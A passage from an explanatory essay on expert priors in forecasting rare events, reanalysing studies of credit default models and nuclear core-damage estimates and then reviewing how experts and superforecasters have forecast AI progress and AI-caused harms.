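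The decline persists when the averages cover the same years. The one-year average starts in 2012 and the three-year average in 2014, but over 2014 to 2018 alone, the uniform prior still averages 95.8 at one year, 86.7 at two and 83.2 at three. Over those same five years, the subjective prior no longer appears to help more at longer horizons. Its lead is 1.5 points at one year, 1.1 at two and 1.5 at three.

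Most of the decline probably comes from having to forecast the z's. To forecast a default three years ahead, Nguyen first had to forecast the firm's debts, profits and share price over the same period, and better coefficients do little to improve the forecast for a firm whose finances have changed unexpectedly. The hidden factor contributes little. With the uniform prior, Nguyen estimates that it returns towards its average at a rate of 0.436 a month, so half of any deviation disappears in about seven weeks and less than 1% is left after a year. Even perfect knowledge of today's hidden factor would therefore hardly improve a one-year forecast.

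### Where the subjective prior came from

The larger problem with Nguyen's comparison is that it involved no experts. Nguyen acknowledges having no data on expert opinion and says that the results depend to some extent on the values assumed for the prior. The journal article prints those values, and they look very much like a summary of the uniform-prior fit to the whole data set. For four of the nine coefficients, ignoring minus signs, the figures are:

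| Coefficient | Uniform-prior estimate | Its standard error | Subjective prior's mean | Subjective prior's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to default | 0.610 | 0.020 | 0.6 | 0.021 |
| Firm's share return | 1.128 | 0.083 | 1.1 | 0.080 |
| S&P 500 return | 0.909 | 0.283 | 0.9 | 0.272 |
| Debts relative to assets | 0.529 | 0.046 | 0.53 | 0.045 |

The other five means match in the same way, truncated to one or two digits. An expert who had never seen the data could not plausibly have produced both the estimates and their standard errors.

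If the prior did come from this fit, the subjective model used the same defaults twice. That would make it more confident without any new information, and the standard errors of the eight observable coefficients did fall by 16 to 20%. The full data set also runs to 2019, so the prior would already reflect the 2012 to 2018 defaults that the model was supposed to forecast, which could easily produce a one-point lead.

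There were also too many defaults for this to be a test of sparse data. The firms' records contain 412 defaults in about 35,400 firm-years, a rate of 1.2% a year. A prior from Kiefer's confident expert would have had less than 2% of the weight in an estimate of that rate. Forecasters of serious AI incidents have far fewer events to outweigh their priors.

### What the accuracy ratio leaves out

The accuracy ratio measures discrimination but not calibration. Halving every firm's default probability doesn't change the ratio, but it halves the expected number of defaults, which an insurer or a regulator usually needs to know.

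Nguyen's estimate of the constant term, which sets the level for all firms, is −3.13 with the uniform prior and −3.46 with the subjective one. That change alone would lower every firm's default rate by 28% without changing the firms' ranking, though changes in other coefficients may have offset it. Because the accuracy ratio measures only ranking, a forecaster couldn't use a one-point difference in it to judge which prior gave the right number of defaults.

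This also limits what the study can show about horizons. Nguyen found that the choice of prior matters little for ranking firms one to three years ahead. That doesn't conflict with the earlier comparison, in which the levels of risk from the expert and Jeffreys priors diverged at long horizons.

Nguyen describes the accuracy ratios for the two priors as "not significantly different" but reports no significance test. The subjective prior is ahead in eight of the 18 yearly comparisons across the three horizons and level in the other ten. This tiny advantage looks consistent, but the comparisons overlap, since a default in 2016 can count at all three horizons. Many of the yearly figures are also simple fractions. With the uniform prior, the one-year figures are 6/7, 7/8 and 11/12 in three of the years and exactly 100% in the other four. An area calculated over hundreds of firms would rarely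 give such simple fractions, which suggests that each figure depends on only a few defaults. If so, one default more or less could outweigh the average difference between the priors.

The article is inconsistent about which prior did better. According to its introduction and results table, the subjective prior did slightly better at every horizon, but according to its conclusion, the uniform prior did slightly better. The table is more reliable because the yearly figures are consistent with the averages it gives.

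Nguyen also argues for the subjective prior on the grounds that it raised the model's log-likelihood from −2,380 to −2,202. The likelihood is the probability that a model with given coefficients assigns to the observed data. A uniform prior favours no coefficients over others, so the fit that uses it should already have found the coefficients with the highest likelihood. The coefficients that the subjective prior leads to can at best equal that likelihood on the same data.

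So a gain of 177 cannot be evidence for the prior. Part of it may arise because Nguyen's formula multiplies the likelihood by the prior's density, but with the article's variances this could add only about 20. The rest probably arose because the uniform-prior fit stopped before reaching its maximum, or because the two totals depend on different simulated paths of the hidden factor.

### Priors built from other loans

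Mortgage data show a larger difference between priors, though again no experts were involved. *Improving the accuracy of credit scoring models* (Wang, Crook and Andreeva, 2025) builds priors by forecasting the model coefficients. Wang's doctoral thesis, *A Comparative Analysis of the Frequentist and Bayesian Approaches to Stress Testing* (2020), describes the same method and gives detailed results.

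Wang fitted a separate logistic regression to the American mortgages issued in each quarter from 1999 to 2013. This gave 60 values for each coefficient, such as the effect of the interest rate on the chance of default. Wang then used a standard time-series method to extrapolate each coefficient to early 2014, and took the forecast as the mean of the prior. Wang combined these priors with samples of roughly 50,000 mortgages from 2004, 2007 or 2011 and tested the resulting models on 50,000 mortgages from 2014. A mortgage counted as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

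Wang reports the Gini coefficient, which is the accuracy ratio under another name. In per cent, the results on the 2014 mortgages were:

| Year of the training mortgages | Defaults among them | Non-informative prior | Prior from the previous year's coefficients | Prior from forecast coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 441 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 48.8 |
| 2007 | 2,344 | 32.2 | 37.2 | 47.8 |
| 2011 | 106 | 47.0 | 47.7 | 49.7 |

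The prior from forecast coefficients helped in all three cases. Perhaps surprisingly, it helped least where defaults were fewest. The gain was under three points with 106 defaults and nearly 16 points with 2,344.

The 2007 sample had plenty of defaults, but they came from the financial crisis, and lending had changed by 2014. For example, after controlling for the other variables, larger loans were more likely to default among the 2007 mortgages but less likely to among the 2004 mortgages. A model trained on 2007 data would therefore rank later borrowers badly, however much data it had. The prior corrected this by adding evidence from other years. The 2004 data gave better forecasts than the 2007 data despite being three years older, so similar conditions seem to have mattered more than a shorter horizon.

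Wang's figures probably overstate what a lender could have gained. The forecast coefficients rely on mortgages issued up to the end of 2013, and it takes two years to see which of those default, so nobody deciding on a loan in 2014 could have had that information. Wang also tried two ways of setting the prior's standard deviations and reported whichever performed better, which biases the comparison in favour of the new method.

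One variant avoids the first problem. For the 2011 sample, Wang also forecast the coefficients using only mortgages issued by the end of 2011, whose outcomes a lender would have known by the start of 2014. This gave an accuracy ratio of 50.1, against 47.0 with the non-informative prior. The 2014 sample contains just 171 defaults, so each figure has a standard error of about four points. The error in the difference should be smaller because both models ranked the same mortgages, but a three-point gain on one test set is still only suggestive.

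The scarcity of new data does matter when the old and new data come from similar conditions. In *Bayesian logistic regression models for credit scoring*, Webster split one data set into "old" and "new" parts, fitted a model to the old part and used its coefficients as the prior for the new. The prior improved predictions when the new part was small and mattered less as it grew, as the updating rule implies. In *Bayesian Methods for Improving Credit Scoring Models*, Posch, Loeffler and Schoene also found in simulations that priors from other data sets gave better default predictions than the standard method without a prior.

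These results favor informative priors, but none of the comparisons involved an expert. The priors that worked came from many other loans described by the same variables. An expert's prior should help in the same way if the expert has learned as much from comparable cases. That is a demanding standard, though someone who has spent a career on BBB-grade loans may well meet it.

### Shocks that hit every borrower at once

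A forecaster who knew the long-run default rate exactly could still be far off in predicting next year's defaults, because a recession hits all borrowers together. *Correlated defaults, temporal correlation, expert information and predictability of default rates* (Kiefer, 2017) extended the earlier loan model to include a factor common to all borrowers, again with priors from an experienced industry expert. This common factor added more uncertainty to the forecasts than the unknown parameters did.

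The single-factor model behind Basel II shows how this can happen. Each borrower's fortunes in a year combine a common shock m, which is the same for everyone, with a private one. If the long-run default rate is p and the correlation between borrowers is ρ, the default rate in a year with shock m is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × m)/√(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a negative m means a bad year. Suppose p is exactly 1% and ρ is 0.05. In nine years out of ten, the default rate will be between 0.29% and 2.2%. Kiefer's confident expert, who did not know p, gave it a 90% chance of being between about 0.48% and 1.8%. The range caused by the shock is wider than the range caused by the expert's ignorance.

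For a bank with 1,000 such loans, next year's default rate is uncertain for three reasons:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Luck of individual borrowers | 0.3 |
| Expert's uncertainty about the long-run rate | 0.4 |
| Common shock, with ρ at 0.05 | 0.6 |

A bank can reduce the effect of individual luck by making more loans, and it can reduce uncertainty about the long-run rate by questioning better experts or waiting for more data. None of these steps reduces the uncertainty from next year's shock. The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, but any correlation above about 0.02 makes the shock a larger source of uncertainty than the long-run rate. Kiefer found a much smaller correlation in the data than Basel II prescribes, so the shock's effect is weaker than the regulations assume.

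The expert's error about the long-run default rate matters more over longer horizons. If each year's shock is independent of the last, good and bad years partly cancel out, and the shocks' contribution to the average default rate over H years shrinks in proportion to 1/√H. The expert's error does not shrink, because it is the same every year. With the figures above, it becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about three years. A good prior therefore helps more in forecasting the total over a decade than in forecasting next year. In practice, the expert's error takes longer than three years to become the larger source, because bad years tend to follow bad years. Kiefer's second extension of the model allows for this.

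Common shocks also make the record less informative, because loans in the same year share that year's shock. With ρ at 0.05, a single year of data gives no more information about the long-run rate than about 240 independent loans would, even if the bank has made a million. The confident expert's prior has a strength of 654 loans, so matching it would take nearly three years of data, however large the bank. A forecaster who ignored the correlation would put almost all the weight on the first year's million loans. If that year were a boom, the forecaster would replace a sound prior with a rate that was far too low.

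## What nuclear accidents show about confident priors

Engineers who estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident may never find out if they are wrong, because most reactors never have one, whereas a bank that misjudges its default rate usually finds out within a few years. The engineers still publish precise estimates, some of them below one in a million a year. Reactors worldwide have had enough accidents to test those estimates roughly.

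### How engineers calculate a core-damage frequency

Core damage means that the nuclear fuel has deteriorated so far that a dangerous amount of radioactive material could escape. A reactor's core-damage frequency is its expected number of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Engineers calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outlines the method in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*:

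1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of power from the grid.
2. For each one, draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works and what the operators do.
3. For each safety system, draw a fault tree, which sets out the combinations of smaller failures that would disable it, and calculate the chance that it fails.
4. Multiply the probabilities along every path that ends in core damage, and add up the paths.

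Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years on average. Each of its two backup generators fails to start 1% of the time, and if both fail, the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. If the generators fail independently, this sequence would cause 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 accidents per reactor-year, or 0.5 per million reactor-years.

Now suppose that in one grid failure out of 1,000, a flood disables both generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to 0.0011, and the path contributes 5.5 accidents per million reactor-years. An analyst who overlooked the flood could have the right failure rate for each generator and still underestimate accidents from this path by a factor of 11.

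*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), an NRC-published defence of the method, reports that the failure rates assumed for components generally agree with operating experience. Early assessments used expert judgement to estimate how often initiating events occur, and those estimates turned out to be too high.

Nobody can check the total core damage frequency in the same way. As *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out, an operating reactor has in practice never suffered core damage, so the figure is a forecast of the time until its first accident. It also depends on judgements about which accident paths to include and how often rare floods and earthquakes happen. The figure is therefore an expert prior for a rate on which there is almost no data.

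Engineers often give this prior as a single number, which leaves its strength unstated. But for the Surry plant in Virginia, a 1990 NRC study of five American plants gave a mean of 0.45 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years and a 90% interval from 0.068 to 1.3. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) reports that the interval came from questioning experts. A Gamma distribution with roughly this mean and spread has a strength of about 35,000 reactor-years, more than double the experience of all the world's reactors up to 2011. Yet Siu and colleagues say that such intervals typically leave out errors in the model and accidents that nobody thought of.

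The observed rate of about one meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years is nearly six times the upper limit of Surry's interval, which is one accident in about 7,700 reactor-years. Lévêque considers the argument that the observed rate falls inside the interval, so experts have no reason to change their minds, but this argument rests on an arithmetical error that puts the upper limit at one in 769.

### Two priors and ten meltdowns

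*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) combines engineers' estimates with the accident record. It counts ten core meltdowns between 1959 and 2011, treating the three at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant as one. Its figures imply about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, so the data alone give 6.67 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

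One prior came from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large assessment of this kind. The study's main estimate was 0.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, but the prior was based on its suggested upper bound of 3. The other prior came from the 1990 study, whose estimates for five plants averaged 0.89 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

| Prior | Prior mean, per 10,000 reactor-years | Weight on the prior | Estimate for 2011, per 10,000 reactor-years |
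|---|---|---|---|
| None (data alone) | – | 0% | 6.67 |
| 1975 upper bound, Gamma(1, 3500) | 2.9 | 19% | 5.99 |
| 1990 average, Gamma(1, 10000) | 1.0 | 40% | 4.39 (4.3 in their text) |

The two expert priors lead to different estimates mostly because one is stronger. With the same mean of 1.0 but a strength of only 3,500 reactor-years, the 1990 prior would have given an estimate of 5.6. Its lower mean accounts for about 0.4 of the difference between the estimates, and its greater strength for about 1.2.

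Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, not the engineers, chose that strength by setting a to 1 in both priors, which makes b the reciprocal of the mean. As a result, the lower a study's estimate of the accident rate, the stronger the prior and the more accidents it takes to correct it. If they had used the 1975 study's main estimate instead of its upper bound, the prior would have been Gamma(1, 20000) and the estimate for 2011 would have been 3.1. With Surry's mean and a strength of 35,000, the estimate would have been 2.3.

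The definition of an accident matters about as much. Rose and Sweeting excluded experimental and military reactors and found four core-melt accidents in 14,766 reactor-years, or 2.7 per 10,000 (*Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, 2018). Lévêque included some of those reactors, counted each Fukushima reactor separately, and found 11 in 14,400, or 7.6 per 10,000.

### Eight accidents against claims of less than one in a million

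The makers of newer reactors claim much lower accident rates. Raju tested these claims in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) for three designs on sale to India or already installed there. The claimed rates per ten million reactor-years were 1 accident for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, 5.1 for Westinghouse's AP1000 and 7.1 for Areva's EPR. By then, commercial reactors had had eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as three. At the EPR's claimed rate, the expected number over that many reactor-years is 0.01.

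Raju started from a uniform prior, which gives a Gamma(9, 15247) posterior, and calculated the posterior probability that the true rate is below each claimed rate. That probability is 5 × 10^−24 for the EPR and even smaller for the other two. Counting Fukushima as one event raises the EPR's probability about 600,000-fold, to 3 × 10^−18, which is still negligible. Counting it once also fits Raju's own explanation of the accidents better, since in that explanation one cause disables many things together.

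That explanation starts with multiplying small probabilities. In 1966, General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years. In March 2011, the tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about one in 100 billion.

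Engineers have known about shared causes of failure for decades. According to Siu and colleagues, the 1975 study drew attention to them, and Westinghouse's figure for the AP1000 allows for floods and earthquakes. Estimating how often a rare shared cause occurs is harder. Lévêque reports that a Japanese model put the annual chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at Fukushima at less than 2 in 100,000. Historians have found six such earthquakes on that coast since 869, an average of one every 190 years, which is more than 200 times the modelled rate.

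People can also be a shared cause of failure. A weak regulator, for example, can undermine several safeguards at once without appearing in the fault tree. Evidence of large tsunamis in the area emerged in the 1980s, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque say that both the plant's operator and the Japanese regulator ignored it. *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) notes that engineers' assessments assume that safety standards are well enforced.

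*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found engineers' estimates to be too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) puts the underestimate at about a hundredfold for events costing over $1 billion.

Raju's test is still weaker evidence against engineers' estimates than its tiny probabilities suggest, because nobody claimed such low rates for the reactors that had the accidents. A fairer test uses what engineers said about reactors of that era. The chance of six or more accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is about one in 7,000 at the 1975 study's main estimate and 31% at its upper bound. The main estimate was therefore far too low as a forecast for the world, but the upper bound was reasonable.

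The study was about American plants, however. American light-water reactors have had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Even if the study's main estimate was right, there was a 17% chance of at least one such accident in that time, so the American record is too short to show that the engineers were wrong about American reactors.

### The case for the engineers

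Siu and colleagues object to any estimate that divides accidents by reactor-years, because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Even within the United States, the assessed risk differs between plants by more than a factor of ten, and owners have changed many plants in response to accidents and to the assessments themselves. If an owner replaces a weak pump found during an assessment, for example, the old accident rate no longer applies.

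The timing of the accidents supports this objection. Nine of the ten meltdowns on Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's list happened by 1989, in roughly the first third of the reactor-years. On Raju's shorter list, the industry had five accidents in its first 5,061 reactor-years and then none until Fukushima, about 9,500 reactor-years later.

This makes it possible to check the 1990 study's prior against what happened next. The following forecasts use Raju's list up to 1989 and the prior Gamma(1, 10000):

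| Basis of the forecast | Accidents expected in the next 9,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Record to 1989 alone | 9.4 |
| Record combined with the 1990 prior | 3.8 |
| 1990 prior alone | 0.95 |

The one disaster in this period was Fukushima, which involved three reactors. The expert prior made the forecast much better whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. If it counts as one, a forecaster would have done best to ignore the accident record and trust the engineers entirely. This is a real success for an expert prior over two decades, though it rests on one period with one disaster and applies a study of five American plants to the whole world.

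Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also fitted a model in which the accident rate changes by a constant percentage each year. The estimated rate falls by about 11% a year and reaches 3.2 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years in 2011. That is close to engineers' recent estimates for American plants, which average about 5 per 100,000 according to Siu and colleagues.

The same trend implies that reactors became about 400 times safer between 1959 and 2011, which is hard to believe. Rose and Sweeting examined two larger sets of less serious accidents and incidents. The rate fell only 2.5-fold between 1963 and 2010 in one set, and they found no evidence of improvement in the other. Better reporting could have hidden some of the progress, but probably not a factor of 100.

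To address the argument that safety has improved, Raju uses a second model in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, by up to 50-fold over the whole record. The probability that the EPR's claimed rate is right rises to 3 × 10^−16, or 1 × 10^−11 if Fukushima counts as one accident. Raju concludes that improving safety cannot justify the claims for newer reactors.

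That reply depends heavily on the limit of 50. Even at the fastest improvement Raju allows, the final rate is only about 12.5 times lower than the average over the whole record, whereas the EPR's claimed rate is about 740 times lower than the observed average. A smooth trend also cannot represent a new design that is suddenly much safer than its predecessors. The accidents at old reactors do not refute the EPR's figure, but operating experience does not support it either. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take over four million reactor-years without an accident.

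The Boeing 787 provides better evidence for Raju's side. Boeing estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. The estimate was for a new design, and experience with that same design contradicted it.

Raju also asks whether the manufacturers believe their own figures. Indian law caps compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees. At the accident rate claimed for Kudankulam, insuring against that liability would cost around 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, yet foreign suppliers have refused to accept even part of it. Their refusal is weak evidence about the accident rate, because they may fear that a future government would ignore the cap, but forecasters should still be wary of a prior from experts who won't take on financial risk based on it.

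### When the rate itself changes

The effect of Fukushima on the estimated risk depends far more on whether the model lets the rate change than on which expert supplied the prior. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared four models, with these results per 10,000 reactor-years:

| Model | Estimate for 2010 | Estimate for 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, data alone | 6.18 | 6.67 | 8% higher |
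| Constant rate, 1990 prior | 4.07 | 4.39 | 8% higher |
| Steadily falling rate | 0.097 | 0.32 | 3.3 times as high |
| Drifting rate | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times as high |

Their abstract describes the last change as a factor of ten, but their main text and results table both give the larger figure.

In a model with a constant accident rate, a tenth accident changes the estimate little, because the nine earlier ones count as much as the new one, however old they are. In the drifting-rate model, a year's data lose about 19% of their weight each year. By 2010 the nine earlier accidents together counted about a fortieth as much as a new one, so Fukushima dominated the estimate.

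Neither the constant-rate models nor the drifting-rate model is convincing. The constant-rate estimates change too little after Fukushima, because a meltdown at an experimental reactor in 1959 surely reveals less about today's reactors than Fukushima does. But the drifting-rate estimate for 2011 implies 0.85 meltdowns a year in a world fleet of 433 reactors, up from 0.02 a year just before the accident. Raju's record, which runs to the end of 2012, contains no further meltdown. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque defend a large increase because Fukushima exposed problems that other plants may share, such as hazardous sites and weak regulators. Those problems justify a substantial increase, but hardly a 44-fold one.

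It is unclear from the data which model to use for the worst accidents. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested the ten meltdowns and found them inconsistent with a model of independent accidents at a constant rate. They add that accidents with large releases of radiation, taken alone, would tend to pass the same test. There have been so few of these that passing would be only weak evidence for the model.

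A prior can be centred on the wrong value, as the 1975 study's main estimate was for the world's reactors, or be too strong, as the Surry interval probably was. But switching between Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's two expert priors changes the estimate for 2011 by only about a quarter. The data-only estimate falls by a factor of about 20 when a steadily falling rate replaces the constant one, and roughly triples when the rate is allowed to drift. Forecasters who consult experts should therefore ask how large the risk is now and also whether it is rising or falling, and how fast.

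## How well AI harms have been forecast, and what carries over from other fields

A forecaster who wants an expert prior for AI incidents will probably ask AI researchers or generalists with a good record of prediction. Both groups have made enough dated forecasts about AI that others can check some of them. Almost all the forecasts that have come due concern what AI can do rather than the harm it causes, so they are much better evidence of how well these people understand the technology than of how well they can estimate an incident rate.

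### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war and 80 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. They made forecasts alone and in teams for several months, and could earn money by persuading others. The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on such questions they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

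The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and a quarter giving 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds. In a later project with 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute found a wider gap. Experts worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

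By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. They gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
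| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was between two and four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for trusting the experts on AI if the outcomes were independent. But language models improved faster than expected, which affected all four outcomes, so the evidence is closer to a single ratio of about three. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

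Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not beat the trend algorithm. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Scores for forecasts of rare incidents can mislead for the same reason, because a forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen can look excellent for years.

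The institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their view of long-run risk. Weighting participants by their accuracy so far would therefore do little to settle the disagreement about extinction.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Each question has written criteria for deciding the outcome, and accurate forecasters earn more. The panel will run for at least three years and repeat some questions, so it should eventually show who updates well.

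Most of the panel's questions are still open, but some forecasts have already proved too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one such case. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by early May AI had almost reached the level forecast for the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists several more forecasts that were too low. Todd is a member of the panel, and these comparisons are not the panel's official accuracy scores.

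| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
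| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Some of these misses are less serious than they look, but the FrontierMath miss is much harder to excuse. The programming test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five when the median expert expected about two.

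AI also solved a major mathematics problem much earlier than most experts expected. In mid-2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous and each carry a $1 million prize. If the chance were the same every year, that forecast would imply about a 7% chance by September 2026, when OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

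One-year forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other tests were fairly close, but the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. That miss matters more than the others for forecasting incidents, because skill at hacking can lead directly to them.

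AI has also reached capability thresholds related to biological weapons earlier than expected. In a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had crossed one critical threshold in early 2025, though most of the experts had not expected this before 2030.

These results don't show how far ahead AI forecasts can be trusted. Forecasters got some one-year questions right, but AI passed or nearly reached some of LEAP's end-of-2026 forecasts within months. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that the accuracy of AI forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus did not vary with the time between a question's closing and its outcome. About 70% of those forecasts beat a uniform guess over the possible range, but their average score was far below the site's average for similar questions on all topics.

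AI models are another possible source of priors. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters' result on ForecastBench by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. The human forecasts date from 2024 and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. It also gives little information about how well AI forecasts rare disasters, since few occur in time to be scored.

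### A forecast of 50 deaths or $100 billion

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

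The post then gives a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031 for both experts and superforecasters. This figure shouldn't be used as the prior because it is almost certainly conditional on the event happening by 2050. The sentence before it starts with that condition and gives a 50% chance by 2035. LEAP's previous survey also asked about human-level AI in two steps, first for the chance that it arrives before 2100 and then for the year if it does.

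The numbers also fit the conditional reading better. Given the condition, the experts' chance of an event by 2035 is half of 62%, or 31%. If their chance by 2031 were already 25%, the next four years would add only six percentage points, and the implied yearly rate would fall by more than half.

If the one-in-four figure is conditional, the experts' forecasts imply a 15.5% chance (0.25 × 0.62) of at least one event by the end of 2031, and the superforecasters' imply 17.5% (0.25 × 0.70). A chance P of at least one event in t years corresponds to a yearly rate of −ln(1 − P)/t. About 5.5 years remained when the survey closed, so the rate is 0.031 events a year for the experts and 0.035 for the superforecasters. If the one-in-four figure is unconditional, the rate is 0.052 for both groups.

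The same calculation for later periods gives:

| Period | Experts, events per year | Superforecasters, events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2031 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| 2036 to 2050 | 0.040 | 0.052 |

These rates are approximate, because multiplying two medians does not give the median of the product. But they rise after 2031, which a Gamma prior on a constant rate could not produce. If the rate were constant but unknown, each year without an event would make lower rates more likely, so the implied yearly rate would fall over time. The panel seems to expect the danger to grow for about a decade.

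Other groups give much higher figures for events that sound similar. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* shows that forecasters gave an 80% chance to an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. That is about 0.23 events a year, more than seven times the LEAP experts' rate. Metaculus' threshold for deaths is twice LEAP's, but its threshold for damage is one-hundredth of LEAP's, which probably explains most of the gap.

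MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes. Its examples of catastrophe include a million deaths, $100 billion of damage and the collapse of democratic norms. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be little more than 10%. Adding up answers to separate questions would therefore be a poor way to build a prior.

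The panel's harm estimates also depend on how fast AI improves, and the panel has tended to underestimate that speed. The median expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid. An expert with those estimates who shifted 30 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise their overall estimate by 1.2 percentage points. The experts may be slow to make such changes. Over the nine months to May 2026, those who answered both times raised their expectation of AI's overall impact by only 0.2 levels on a ten-level scale.

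### The case against such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, think governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

One way to forecast a harm is to count past cases. Car insurers can do this because next year's drivers resemble last year's. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. But a forecaster mainly needs to know whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and can't learn that from any of these.

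A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids so large that no one has seen one hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how impacts become less frequent as size increases, and physics gives the size that would cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory for technological progress and politics.

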